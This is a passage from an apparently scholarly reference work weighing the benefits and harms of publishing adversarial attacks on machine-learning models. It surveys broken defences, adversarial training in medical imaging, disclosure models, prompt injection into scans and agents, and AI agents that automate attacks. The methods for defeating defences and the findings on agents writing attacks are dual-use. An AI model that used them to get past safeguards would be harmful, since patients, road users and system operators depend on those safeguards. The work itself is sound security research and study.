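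### What researchers wrote about their own work

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include an impact statement describing the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) used these statements to study the values of researchers who work on attacks and defences. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "attack" and "robust", then checked the results by hand and kept 91, of which 88 had an impact statement.

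At least two of the four researchers read each statement and answered a fixed set of questions about it. They discussed any disagreement until they reached the same answer.

| What the statement did | Number out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work | 58 |
| Named no negative impact | 43 |
| Named a security risk | 23 |
| Named another kind of harm to society | 13 |
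| Gave a specific example of how people might use the work | 36 |
| Treated robustness as good in itself | 62 |
| Treated attackers as bad and defenders as good | 38 |
| Discussed the ethics of doing the research | 5 |

Only about a quarter of the statements mentioned any security risk, even though the conference had asked for both positive and negative effects. The most common risk mentioned was that someone would use a published attack to cause harm. Most statements that gave an example of a use said that robustness would make machine learning safe for self-driving cars and health care.

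These numbers describe what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they thought. The requirement was new, and many authors seem to have treated it as a formality. A team could also have considered the risks carefully but left them out of a short paragraph at the end of a technical paper. Deciding whether a statement treats robustness as good in itself is partly a matter of interpretation, and Albert and colleagues had their own position on the question. But they classified 15 statements as unclear and only 11 as rejecting the assumption, so the pattern would hold even if they had misclassified a fair number of statements.

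The low figure for research ethics matters most to the case for publishing attacks. Security researchers defend publication by weighing what attackers gain against what defenders gain. If nearly half of the statements named no negative effect, their authors accepted the conclusion that publishing is justified without showing that they had weighed those gains.

### Systems that people have reason to resist

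Albert and colleagues go further and question whether defenders deserve to win. Governments and companies use machine learning for facial recognition, hiring and credit checks, often on people who never agreed to it. Someone who alters a photograph so that a face-recognition system can't identify them is an attacker in the technical sense, and research that makes the system robust helps whoever operates it. The researchers think attacks could also help test whether a model is biased or was trained on people's data without consent. They argue that a field which assumes attackers are bad is unlikely to develop such tests.

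Albert and colleagues also looked at who funded the 91 papers. Of these, 32 had funding from the military, 60 from other parts of government and 28 from industry, with some papers in more than one group. They do not claim that military money leads directly to weapons, but they point out that funders can influence what researchers consider a problem.

The objection has little force against a system that detects tumours or collapsed lungs. The patient and the hospital both want the right answer, and an attack on the model would harm the patient. The objection is stronger for an insurer's model that decides whether to pay for treatment, because robustness would block both fraud and the workarounds that Slee defends. Anyone who defends robustness here would have to explain how doctors and patients could openly challenge a wrong decision.

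Cars are a more difficult case because they both drive and record. Pedestrians need cars to detect them so that they aren't hit, but they may object to being identified by the cameras of every passing vehicle. An attack that defeats one of these functions may also defeat the other. A shirt whose pattern hides its wearer from a surveillance camera's person detector might protect their privacy in a shopping centre, but a shirt of this kind could get its wearer hit by a car on a road, as Wang, Luo and colleagues showed in a simulation. Someone who wants privacy from a car would be safer with an attack that prevents the car from recognising their face but still lets it detect them as a person, or with a law that limits what the car may record.

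Health care and driving are among the best examples researchers could have chosen to justify work on robustness, because errors in most medical and driving tasks harm the person the system is supposed to protect. But the same methods also work in harmful applications. Yang and colleagues, in one of the few impact statements to raise this problem, pointed out that no technique for robustness "can be applied only to positive-impact applications". For example, a training method that helps a car recognise a stop sign covered in stickers could also help a camera recognise a protester wearing face paint.

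## What attack research gives defenders

A published attack can help defenders by testing a defence, giving developers examples to train a model on, or warning a product's maker. The evidence is strongest for testing, where attacks have repeatedly exposed defences that did not work.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Running PGD against a defended model and counting the errors can make a defence look effective even when the model is as easy to fool as before. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails if the defence makes the gradient useless.

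If software rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, a tiny change to a pixel of 0.52 still gives 0.5, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But moving a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and enough such changes can still fool the model.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of this problem:

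- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random, so the gradient from one run misleads the attacker about the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence puts the image through so many steps of calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

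They found a way around each. The attacker gets past rounding by running the real defence to get the model's answer, but calculating the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. The attacker gets past randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, which is the expectation-over-transformation method behind the 3D-printed turtle. The attacker gets past long calculations by rewriting the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through them.

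The researchers then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that all nine resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had said that it was computationally impossible for an attack to consider more of the random choices, but an attack that did so cut the model's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

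Another of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers also trained the model on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced this to 30%, while a model with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The encoding had made the model weaker because its designers had trained it against an attack that was too easy to resist.

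Results that should make a tester suspicious include a one-step attack that works better than a repeated one, a black-box attack that works better than a white-box one, and an attack that fails even when it may change the image without limit. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, since a black-box attack lowered its accuracy to 67% but its designers' white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the absence of such signs as proof that a defence was sound, although the signs don't catch every unsound defence.

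### Thirteen more defences

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Almost no designers tested their defences against such attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The researchers attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defences, and they got around all thirteen.

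One of these defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, passes on only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero, whereas an ordinary network typically passes on every positive output. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps instead of changing smoothly. The designers intended this to make the gradient useless to attackers. They reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training.

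Tramèr and colleagues measured the slope over a wider range. Suppose that the loss stays flat but jumps by 0.1 each time a pixel rises by 0.001. The slope at almost any single point is zero. But the loss at 0.01 above the starting value is 2.0 higher than at 0.01 below it, so the average slope is

2.0 / 0.02 = 100

The real attack estimated the slope at each of 100 steps from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, about two million evaluations per image. It cut accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. That many evaluations is practical for a researcher with a copy of the model, but not for an outsider who has to send each query to a hospital or an insurer.

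The table shows results for four defences on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change each colour value by up to about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Defence | Accuracy reported by its designers | Accuracy after the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
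| Classifier built from adversarially trained detectors | 55% | 37% |

The error-correcting defence used several networks that each answered a different yes-or-no question, and chose the category that best matched their answers. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image the same flat grey, so no model could do better than 10% on ten equally common categories. The result should have alerted the designers that their test was flawed. The attack had failed because of an unstable calculation at the end of the defence, so Tramèr and colleagues removed that calculation.

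The last defence in the table was much better. Its designers seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right, and the team at first expected the defence to survive. The flaw was in the designers' test attack, which tried to fool all the detectors when it needed to fool only one. The defence kept some of its strength but did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

Another of the thirteen defenses tried to detect attacks instead of resisting them. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the model's scores changed in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then made adversarial examples whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another category, and the defense caught none of them. Ma and colleagues' detectors for medical images could fail in the same way, so an insurer shouldn't assume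 they would catch a clinic that knew about them.

Tramèr and colleagues found faults in all thirteen defences they tested. The designers and conference reviewers had missed these faults, which is strong evidence that defenders need attack research. The team chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. They also found that no single attack would have worked on every defence, and they conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test. A hospital that wanted to check a supplier's claims would therefore need people able to attack the product.

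### Training on attacks

Adversarial training uses attacks as part of the defence. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss, adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every change in δ no larger than e

Here δ is the perturbation, E is the average over the training images, and the other symbols mean the same as in PGD. The inner part finds the worst perturbation for each image, and the outer part finds the parameters that minimize the average loss under those perturbations. Nobody can calculate the worst perturbation exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. They attack a batch of images, adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered versions, and repeat with the next batch. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

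The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients in 2018 both used this approach. It has improved since, but it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public ranking with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives averages for three of its four groups.

| Images and bound | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost against an ordinary model |
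|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack, up from 47% in 2018. But the best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered images, so the robust one made about thirteen times as many errors on them. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier, so a newer one may do better. For about half of the 186 models, he had to use a similar architecture for the comparison, so the last column is approximate.

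The protection is also narrow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that training on small changes to every pixel gives only limited resistance to perturbations measured in other ways. A model could do well in this ranking and still misread a sign with a few large stickers on it.

### What the lost accuracy would mean for patients

Results from everyday photographs may not carry over to medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used five sets of small medical images to measure how much accuracy models lose when trained to resist attacks. They first looked for the cause of this loss. They altered each training image so that a model put it in a randomly chosen category, then labelled the image with that category. To a specialist, the images would have looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new model trained only on these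 images still classified 59% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

The new model can only have learned from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns, invisible to people, that help tell the categories apart. Ordinary models use these patterns, and an attacker can easily change them. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore them, which makes it harder to fool but also discards useful information.

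The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each category) for the two sets where the researchers report the drop in accuracy in detail. The corrupted images had ordinary defects such as blur, noise and poor contrast.

| Images | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, unaltered | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
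| Retina, unaltered | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retina, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Under attack, the ordinary models got almost everything wrong, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74% across the five sets. Without attacks, however, the adversarially trained tissue model would make about 1,250 more errors per 10,000 images than the ordinary one, if we treat balanced accuracy as ordinary accuracy. Even if it scored 74% under attack, it would make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about 14% of the images. Nothing in the record of real attacks suggests a rate near that.

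Poor image quality could be a better reason to use adversarial training. By the same calculation, the robust retinal model would do better than the ordinary one if more than about 24% of scans were as degraded as those in the test. A clinic with bad equipment might have that many degraded scans even if nobody attacks it. However, the researchers did not train the ordinary models on degraded images, and doing so might bring much of the same benefit. They also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the figures may not apply to full-size scans.

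Other medical studies found little or no loss of accuracy from adversarial training. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained models on 191,027 chest X-rays. They gave the network two sets of normalisation settings, which rescale the signals between layers, and used one set for ordinary images and the other for adversarial ones. The resulting model did not differ significantly from an ordinary one in AUC, the share of diseased patients it found or the share of healthy patients it cleared. On smaller datasets, standard adversarial training with one set of settings did reduce accuracy. Even the two-set method did worse on pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of the X-rays.

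This result is encouraging, but a hospital would have to choose one set of settings before it knew whether an image had been attacked. A model that is accurate with the settings used for ordinary images may still be vulnerable to attacks when it runs with those settings.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues found that adversarial training also produced more useful maps of the pixels that most influenced each diagnosis. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (clearly pointing to the disease). For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 with the ordinary model and 2.69 with the adversarially trained one. A clinician could use a better map to check the model's answer even if nobody ever attacked the model.

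The performance lost to adversarial training may also depend on the task. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports no statistically significant loss for a model that judges the quality of CT images. A developer would therefore have to measure the loss for each product.

### Defences with a proof

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may still succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer for a given image.

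Randomised smoothing is a common method. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and returns the category that the model chooses most often. If the model chooses that category with probability p, which must be above one half, no attacker can change the answer with a perturbation smaller than

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of the perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

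With s = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. An attacker who changed a single colour value would have to move it by nearly a third of its range to exceed the limit. But a 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 values, and a change spread evenly over all of them reaches the limit when each value moves by about a fifth of one brightness step. More noise would extend the guarantee but also hide details that the model needs for an accurate diagnosis.

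A certificate would at least end the cycle in which one team publishes a defence and another breaks it. But it does not cover attacks outside its threat model, such as a large patch, an added tumour or an instruction written on the scan.

### Warnings to makers

A warning helps only if the maker can change something. Carlini warned OpenAI about a flaw that revealed part of a model, and also warned the owners of image datasets. These warnings led to fixes, but they concerned digital services or files that the owners could correct quickly.

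Such effects are harder to trace in cars and hospitals. Tesla responded to Tencent's lane-marking test by saying that a driver could override the system, and did not promise a repair. Wang and colleagues reported their sign tests to the manufacturers, but a carmaker can change its software without saying why. Finlayson and colleagues expect new defences to reach patients slowly because hospital software is hard to update.

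Language model developers do respond to attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that companies may update their models as new attacks appear, often without announcing it. These changes may protect users, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published example.

Attack researchers also warn the people who design defences. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they had attacked before publishing. All but one group replied, and they all accepted that the attacks worked. This probably helped other researchers most, because they could stop building on failed ideas.

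### Checking the image instead of the model

Some safeguards work even if the model stays easy to fool. For example, Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a hash, or fingerprint, of each image at capture. This would expose perturbations, as well as text added to a scan on its way to the hospital or a tumour inserted as the scan crosses the hospital network. The check doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy or depend on knowing which attack to expect.

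The attacker must not be able to replace the stored hash. Anyone can calculate a hash, so a clinic that controlled both the photograph and the record could alter the photograph before storing its hash. A camera or scanner could prevent this by signing the hash with a secret key that its operator can't read. Unlike the classifier, such a system would satisfy Kerckhoffs' principle.

Harmless processing, such as compressing, resizing or converting an image, also changes its hash, so the hospital would need to check the original file or record each permitted change. Finlayson and colleagues think health care could manage this because it already follows strict procedures, and they suggest extending the US rules for clinical laboratories to cover hashing.

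A fingerprint can't reveal anything done before capture, such as sticking a patch on the lens, so it offers cars little protection against physical attacks. Cars need other safeguards, such as an emergency brake with its own sensor or the sign memory that some models already seem to have.

### A decade of work on defences

A sceptic could still object that so many papers have produced meagre results. Researchers have made steady progress against small perturbations, but even the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison misclassified a quarter of the images under attack. *Ares* (2022) notes that the threat still did not motivate practitioners, despite the vast number of attacks and defences. It attributes this to unrealistic threat models and a lack of tools for studying how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

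Rando and colleagues make a similar criticism from inside the field. Two of the four, Carlini and Tramèr, also helped to break the thirteen defences. They write that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved even though it is a "toy" problem, and that the move to language models has made matters worse in several ways:

- Success is harder to define. An image classifier is either right or wrong, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.
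- The attacks have no natural limit. Researchers can bound the change to a pixel, but an attacker can write any text at all.
- Searching for the worst attack is harder. Gradients work poorly on words, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than software does.
- Tests are hard to repeat, because companies change their models without notice.

The first point matters less in medicine. When Clusmann and colleagues put instructions into cancer images, they could count how often each model failed to report the cancer. Rando and colleagues accept that the aim of a prompt injection is often clear. The other difficulties still make a reassuring result hard to interpret. If a hospital's model resists every instruction that testers think of, an attacker may still find wording that works.

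Rando and colleagues also consider the more hopeful views that newer models are harder to attack and that the filters and other safeguards companies now add may be good enough in practice. They reply that a lower average failure rate does not ensure security in the worst case, and that outsiders have difficulty testing complicated, secret safeguards. Their reply is strongest where an attacker can keep trying until something works. A hospital that mainly worries about rare, clumsy attempts could reasonably care more about the average failure rate.

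They still see two good reasons for attack research: to study weaknesses in real systems and to understand adversarial machine learning as a science. They ask authors to state which reason applies, so that others can judge the work accordingly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a scientific reason. Small perturbations can make a model that outperforms people do no better than guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. This is a respectable reason to study attacks, but an author who gives it cannot also cite the danger to patients and road users without showing that the attack could reach them.

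Exposing a bad defence is useful even when nobody has a better one. Without the work of 2018 and 2020, a developer could have adopted k-Winners-Take-All, accepted some loss of accuracy, and told hospitals that the product withstood half of all attacks. A hospital that believed this might have dropped the human check that actually protected its patients. The benefit is greatest when someone is about to rely on the defence, so researchers would do more good if they tested the protections in products on sale as thoroughly as they test those in one another's papers.

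## What attack research gives attackers, and how to weigh the two

Published attacks have stopped developers from relying on defences that don't work. They may also teach attackers something, but too few real attacks have been recorded to measure how much. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, proposed a way to compare the two effects.

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such arguments often work for software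 flaws, but warn AI researchers against taking them for granted.

### What decides who benefits

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework starts with counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would have gained the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might work it out alone or hear it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the possibility that a rival research group would soon have published the same result. Researchers often give this reason, but every group could use it to excuse itself. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

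To use attack research, attackers must also find it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Research on defences can help them too. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When they removed the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

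Defenders benefit from attack research only if they didn't already know about the problem and a fix exists. Some weaknesses disappear after a small change, while others are part of how a system works. The fix then has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can change its code for everyone at once, but each owner of a building with the kind of lock Blaze studied had to replace the hardware.

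Shevlane and Dafoe use nuclear research as an extreme case. If scientists had published methods for enriching uranium in the 1960s, more countries could have built bombs, but those methods would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

### Which attackers gain most

Let a be the probability that a person could carry out an attack after reading about it, and d the probability that they would have discovered it anyway. Publication raises their chance of being able to attack by a − d. The numbers in this table are invented.

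| Attacker | a | d | a − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can't program | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Competent programmer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Machine-learning specialist | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The programmer gains most, because the first person can't use the result and the specialist hardly needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what the researchers publish. If only a handful of top scientists could have made the discovery, even specialists gain a lot. If the researchers release a program that anyone can run, people with almost no skill gain too.

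Attack research might help an employee at a dishonest clinic who can run someone else's code but would never have thought of following a model's gradient to find an attack.

### How far the argument applies to perturbations

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their main reason is that AI can imitate people, so it often exploits useful social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. A company can't easily stop staff from recognising colleagues by voice. Software might detect the fake, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people.

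They add that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers. Such a company might well have made the discovery itself, so it learns less from publication than an attacker does.

Shevlane and Dafoe make these arguments about text generation and social systems, and they don't test them on perturbations or count how many publications did harm. Part of their reasoning still applies to classifiers, whose sensitivity to small changes is also hard to remove, given the limits of robust training. But a classifier's developer can add safeguards outside the model, such as an independent sensor in a car, which may be easier than changing how people talk on the telephone.

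The point about capable defenders applies more to carmakers than to hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues expect engineers to lead the teams that build vision systems for self-driving cars, whereas hospitals rely heavily on physician-researchers, who tend to have less training in computing. A hospital is therefore more likely to learn something new from a published attack, but less able to act on the technical details.

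Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress. A publication could do some net harm to security and still be worthwhile.

### A simple model

The following model is this reference's own, not Shevlane and Dafoe's. It covers only attackers who could use an attack if they knew about it.

- k is the share of these attackers who would know about it without publication.
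- s is the share of harm that a fix prevents on a system that has it.
- c is the share of systems that receive the fix.

Suppose that no fix comes without publication. Harm is then proportional to k if the researchers stay silent. If they publish, every capable attacker knows, but the fix prevents s·c of the harm, which leaves 1 − s·c. Publishing lowers harm when 1 − s·c is less than k, or

s · c > 1 − k

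The right-hand side is the share of capable attackers who learn of the attack from the publication. If k = 0.9 and s = 0.5, s·c has to exceed 0.1 for publishing to reduce harm, which means the fix must reach more than one system in five. If it reaches one system in ten, s·c is only 0.05, and publishing raises harm from 0.90 to 0.95. If it reaches eight in ten, s·c is 0.40, and harm falls to 0.60.

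The result changes if a private warning would work as well. Suppose the maker would fix the same eight in ten systems after a confidential report. Harm without publication is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, lower than the 0.60 after publication. Publishing would help only if it got more systems fixed, or if the maker wouldn't act without the threat of publication.

The model leaves out several things that could reverse its answer:

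- Attackers may move to the systems without the fix. If they do, protecting 80% of systems prevents much less than 80% of the harm that the fix could prevent.
- They may also adapt to the fix, which lowers s over time.
- Fixes have costs of their own, such as lower accuracy on ordinary scans.
- Attackers differ in how much harm they would do, and many people who could attack have no motive.
- A paper about one flaw may help researchers understand many others.

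Nobody has good estimates of k, s or c for a medical model or a car, but the calculation is still useful for checking arguments. For example, someone who says that attackers already know about an attack is claiming that k is close to 1. Even if that's true, publishing can't reduce harm if the fix reaches nobody.

### How quickly a fix reaches cars and hospitals

A company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis can update the software in every car over the internet. Once it has a fix, c could rise from zero to nearly one within days. Preparing the fix may take much longer, because the company has to test whether a model retrained to read one altered sign has started to misread ordinary ones. Many newer privately owned cars can also update remotely, but an old one may never receive the fix.

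Finlayson and colleagues explain that medical software is slow and expensive to revise because it is often part of one large proprietary system that serves a whole organisation. When US hospitals replaced their 1978 disease codes with an edition published in 1990, the change cost major centres up to $20 million each and took up to 15 years by one estimate. The market is also fragmented, with five suppliers of electronic health records holding about half of it and hundreds of others sharing the rest.

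The disease codes are an extreme example, because changing them affects billing, staff training and many separate programs. Updating one image classifier should be easier, and a supplier that runs it on its own servers could update it for all customers at once. Finlayson and colleagues were also describing hospitals in the 2010s.

Delay can be added to the model by averaging over the life of an attack. Suppose that the attack would stay useful for ten years, that attackers are equally active throughout and that 80% of systems receive the fix after t years. The average share of systems with the fix is

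c = 0.8 · (1 − t / 10)

A one-month delay gives 0.79 and an eight-year delay gives 0.16. With k = 0.9 and s = 0.5 as before, publishing lowers harm with the one-month delay but not with the eight-year delay. The break-even delay is seven and a half years, so a moderately slow hospital would still gain from publication. If only 70% of capable attackers would have known about the attack without publication, the break-even delay falls to two and a half years.

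A hospital may not need to wait for new software, however. It can have clinicians check more of the results, which takes staff time but can start within days.

### A road sign, a scan and a line of text

The attacks in the table differ on every part of the framework.

| | Patch on a road sign | Perturbed scan | Text added to a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers know anyway? | The general method, yes; a design for a particular car, rarely | Yes, the standard methods are public | Probably, by trying phrases |
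| What do they need to use it? | A printer and a design that works on the car | Access to the file and a suitable substitute model | Access to the image or prompt |
| Is there a fix? | A partial one, such as sign memory or retraining | Signed hashes or a human check | A human check, but no reliable fix inside the model |
| How hard is it to spread? | Easy in a centrally run fleet | Slow across many hospitals | Easy for the model's provider, hard for each hospital |

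How much research on road-sign attacks helps attackers depends on what the researchers publish. The general method has been public since 2017, and published designs rarely worked on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested. But a picture of a sign that reliably fools a named car would help anyone with a printer attack that car. Researchers can send the picture privately to the carmaker, which needs it to fix the car. The public needs to know that the car is vulnerable, and researchers can say so without releasing the picture.

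PGD has been public for so long that one more paper applying it to another kind of scan helps attackers little. It also helps defenders little, unless they believed that kind of scan was safe. The best technical fix is a check on the image file, but opinions differ on how practical that is. In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues thought verifying images at every stage between the scanner and the model would be extremely costly and difficult, although they later proposed hashing each image at capture. A new paper may therefore be most useful for persuading hospitals to keep a human check.

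Prompt injection requires the least skill, so k is probably high. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, supports this comparison. It notes that simple algorithms such as PGD break defences for image classifiers far better than any person could, but that people are often more successful than automated attacks against language models. Knowing nothing about gradients is therefore much less of a disadvantage against language models.

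Injected text is hard to defend against. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, five of the defences stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, only one of the five, Progent, still worked. The most effective defences tended to work at the level of the whole system instead of filtering the text or improving the prompt.

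Such protection may be less useful for reading scans. A system can stop an agent from sending money or deleting files even when its model follows injected instructions. But a model that reports a diseased liver as healthy has used no forbidden tool, so there may be no action to block. Even if the provider could update every user's model overnight, s would remain low. Publication could still help by warning clinicians, who may not know that a model can follow instructions written in an image.

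### Whether AI agents replace skill

Until recently, an attacker had to know how to program to use a published method. Coding agents, which write and run software from plain-language instructions, could now do the programming. If they do it well, many more people will fall into the middle range of attackers who gain from a publication.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test for image classifiers. An agent received 1,000 images and the code of a defence, and had to write a program that altered each image, within a standard bound, so that the defended model misclassified it. The team counted a defence as broken if the model's accuracy fell below half its original value.

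The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for defences and found 46 whose code they could still run, which gave them 51 real defences. They added 24 from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. In the final version of the paper, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results with a newer model and with several agents combined.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
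|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The main obstacle was untidy code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defended models running in a usable form, calculated gradients through 22, tried a one-step attack on 13 and then extended it to PGD on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had a usable gradient. In the March 2025 version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

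An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so money was not an obstacle. But an unskilled person could not have repeated the experiment with the tools of the time, because general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The results in the table come from an agent that experts designed for the task.

The benchmark is harder than many real attacks because it tests models with defences. An attacker whose target has none could use ordinary PGD, which takes only a few lines of code. But the benchmark is also easier in one way, because the agent had the target's code and could run the model, while a clinic attacking an insurer's classifier would have to build a substitute. A score of 100% may be out of reach for any attacker. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison kept more than half of their accuracy under attack, so a typical one would count as unbroken.

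These figures are also old for a field that changes quickly. *Auto-ART*, a review from April 2026, still listed the gap between exercises and real code as an open problem, but it relied on the March 2025 figures. Happe and colleagues cite one agent for ordinary hacking whose success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models released around November 2025. A similar gain isn't possible on a benchmark where agents already broke 37% of defences, but today's agents would probably break more defences than those of 2025.

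Newer systems also require less knowledge from the user. *DarkLLM* (2026) describes a language model that turns a written request into a pixel perturbation, and reports that the perturbations transfer well between different vision models. The security company Dreadnode has built an agent that chooses and runs attacks after a user describes the goal. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that the agent covers image classifiers as well as chatbots and reduces weeks of work to hours. This is the company's account of its own product, and in the case study the agent attacked a language model, so the paper does not show how well it works on images.

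Therefore, someone who can't program could probably now run a standard attack on an unprotected model if they have a copy of it. They would still need access to the patient's image and, for most commercial products, a substitute that resembles the real model, and agents are much less help in getting these.

### Whether published work helps the agents

Withholding attack research would protect nobody if agents could attack just as well without it, and early evidence suggested they could. When Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the paper describing an earlier successful attack on a defence, its success rate hardly improved. They concluded that the models were not yet sophisticated enough to use the information.

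A later experiment on language models found the opposite. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of more than 30 attack methods and asked them to invent better ones. The agents produced algorithms that beat all existing methods, but they did significantly worse when they started without the library. With the library, they had working code as well as results to build on, which may explain part of the difference from the 2025 experiment.

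Agents can also turn a description into a working attack. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) presents an agent that reads public descriptions of software flaws, inspects the affected code and writes programs that exploit them. It succeeded with 82.9% of the flaws in one collection and 54.3% in another. Describing a flaw but withholding the attack code may therefore protect ordinary software less than it used to. The same could happen with image attacks, though these tests didn't include any.

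Agents may also make independent discovery more likely. In *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025), a language model designed attacks on image systems that learn new categories from a few examples, and its attacks consistently beat those designed by people. If criminals can get a new attack by asking an agent, k rises and the case for secrecy weakens. For now, agents seem to make published work easier to use while also making attackers less dependent on it.

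### Whether defenders gain as much

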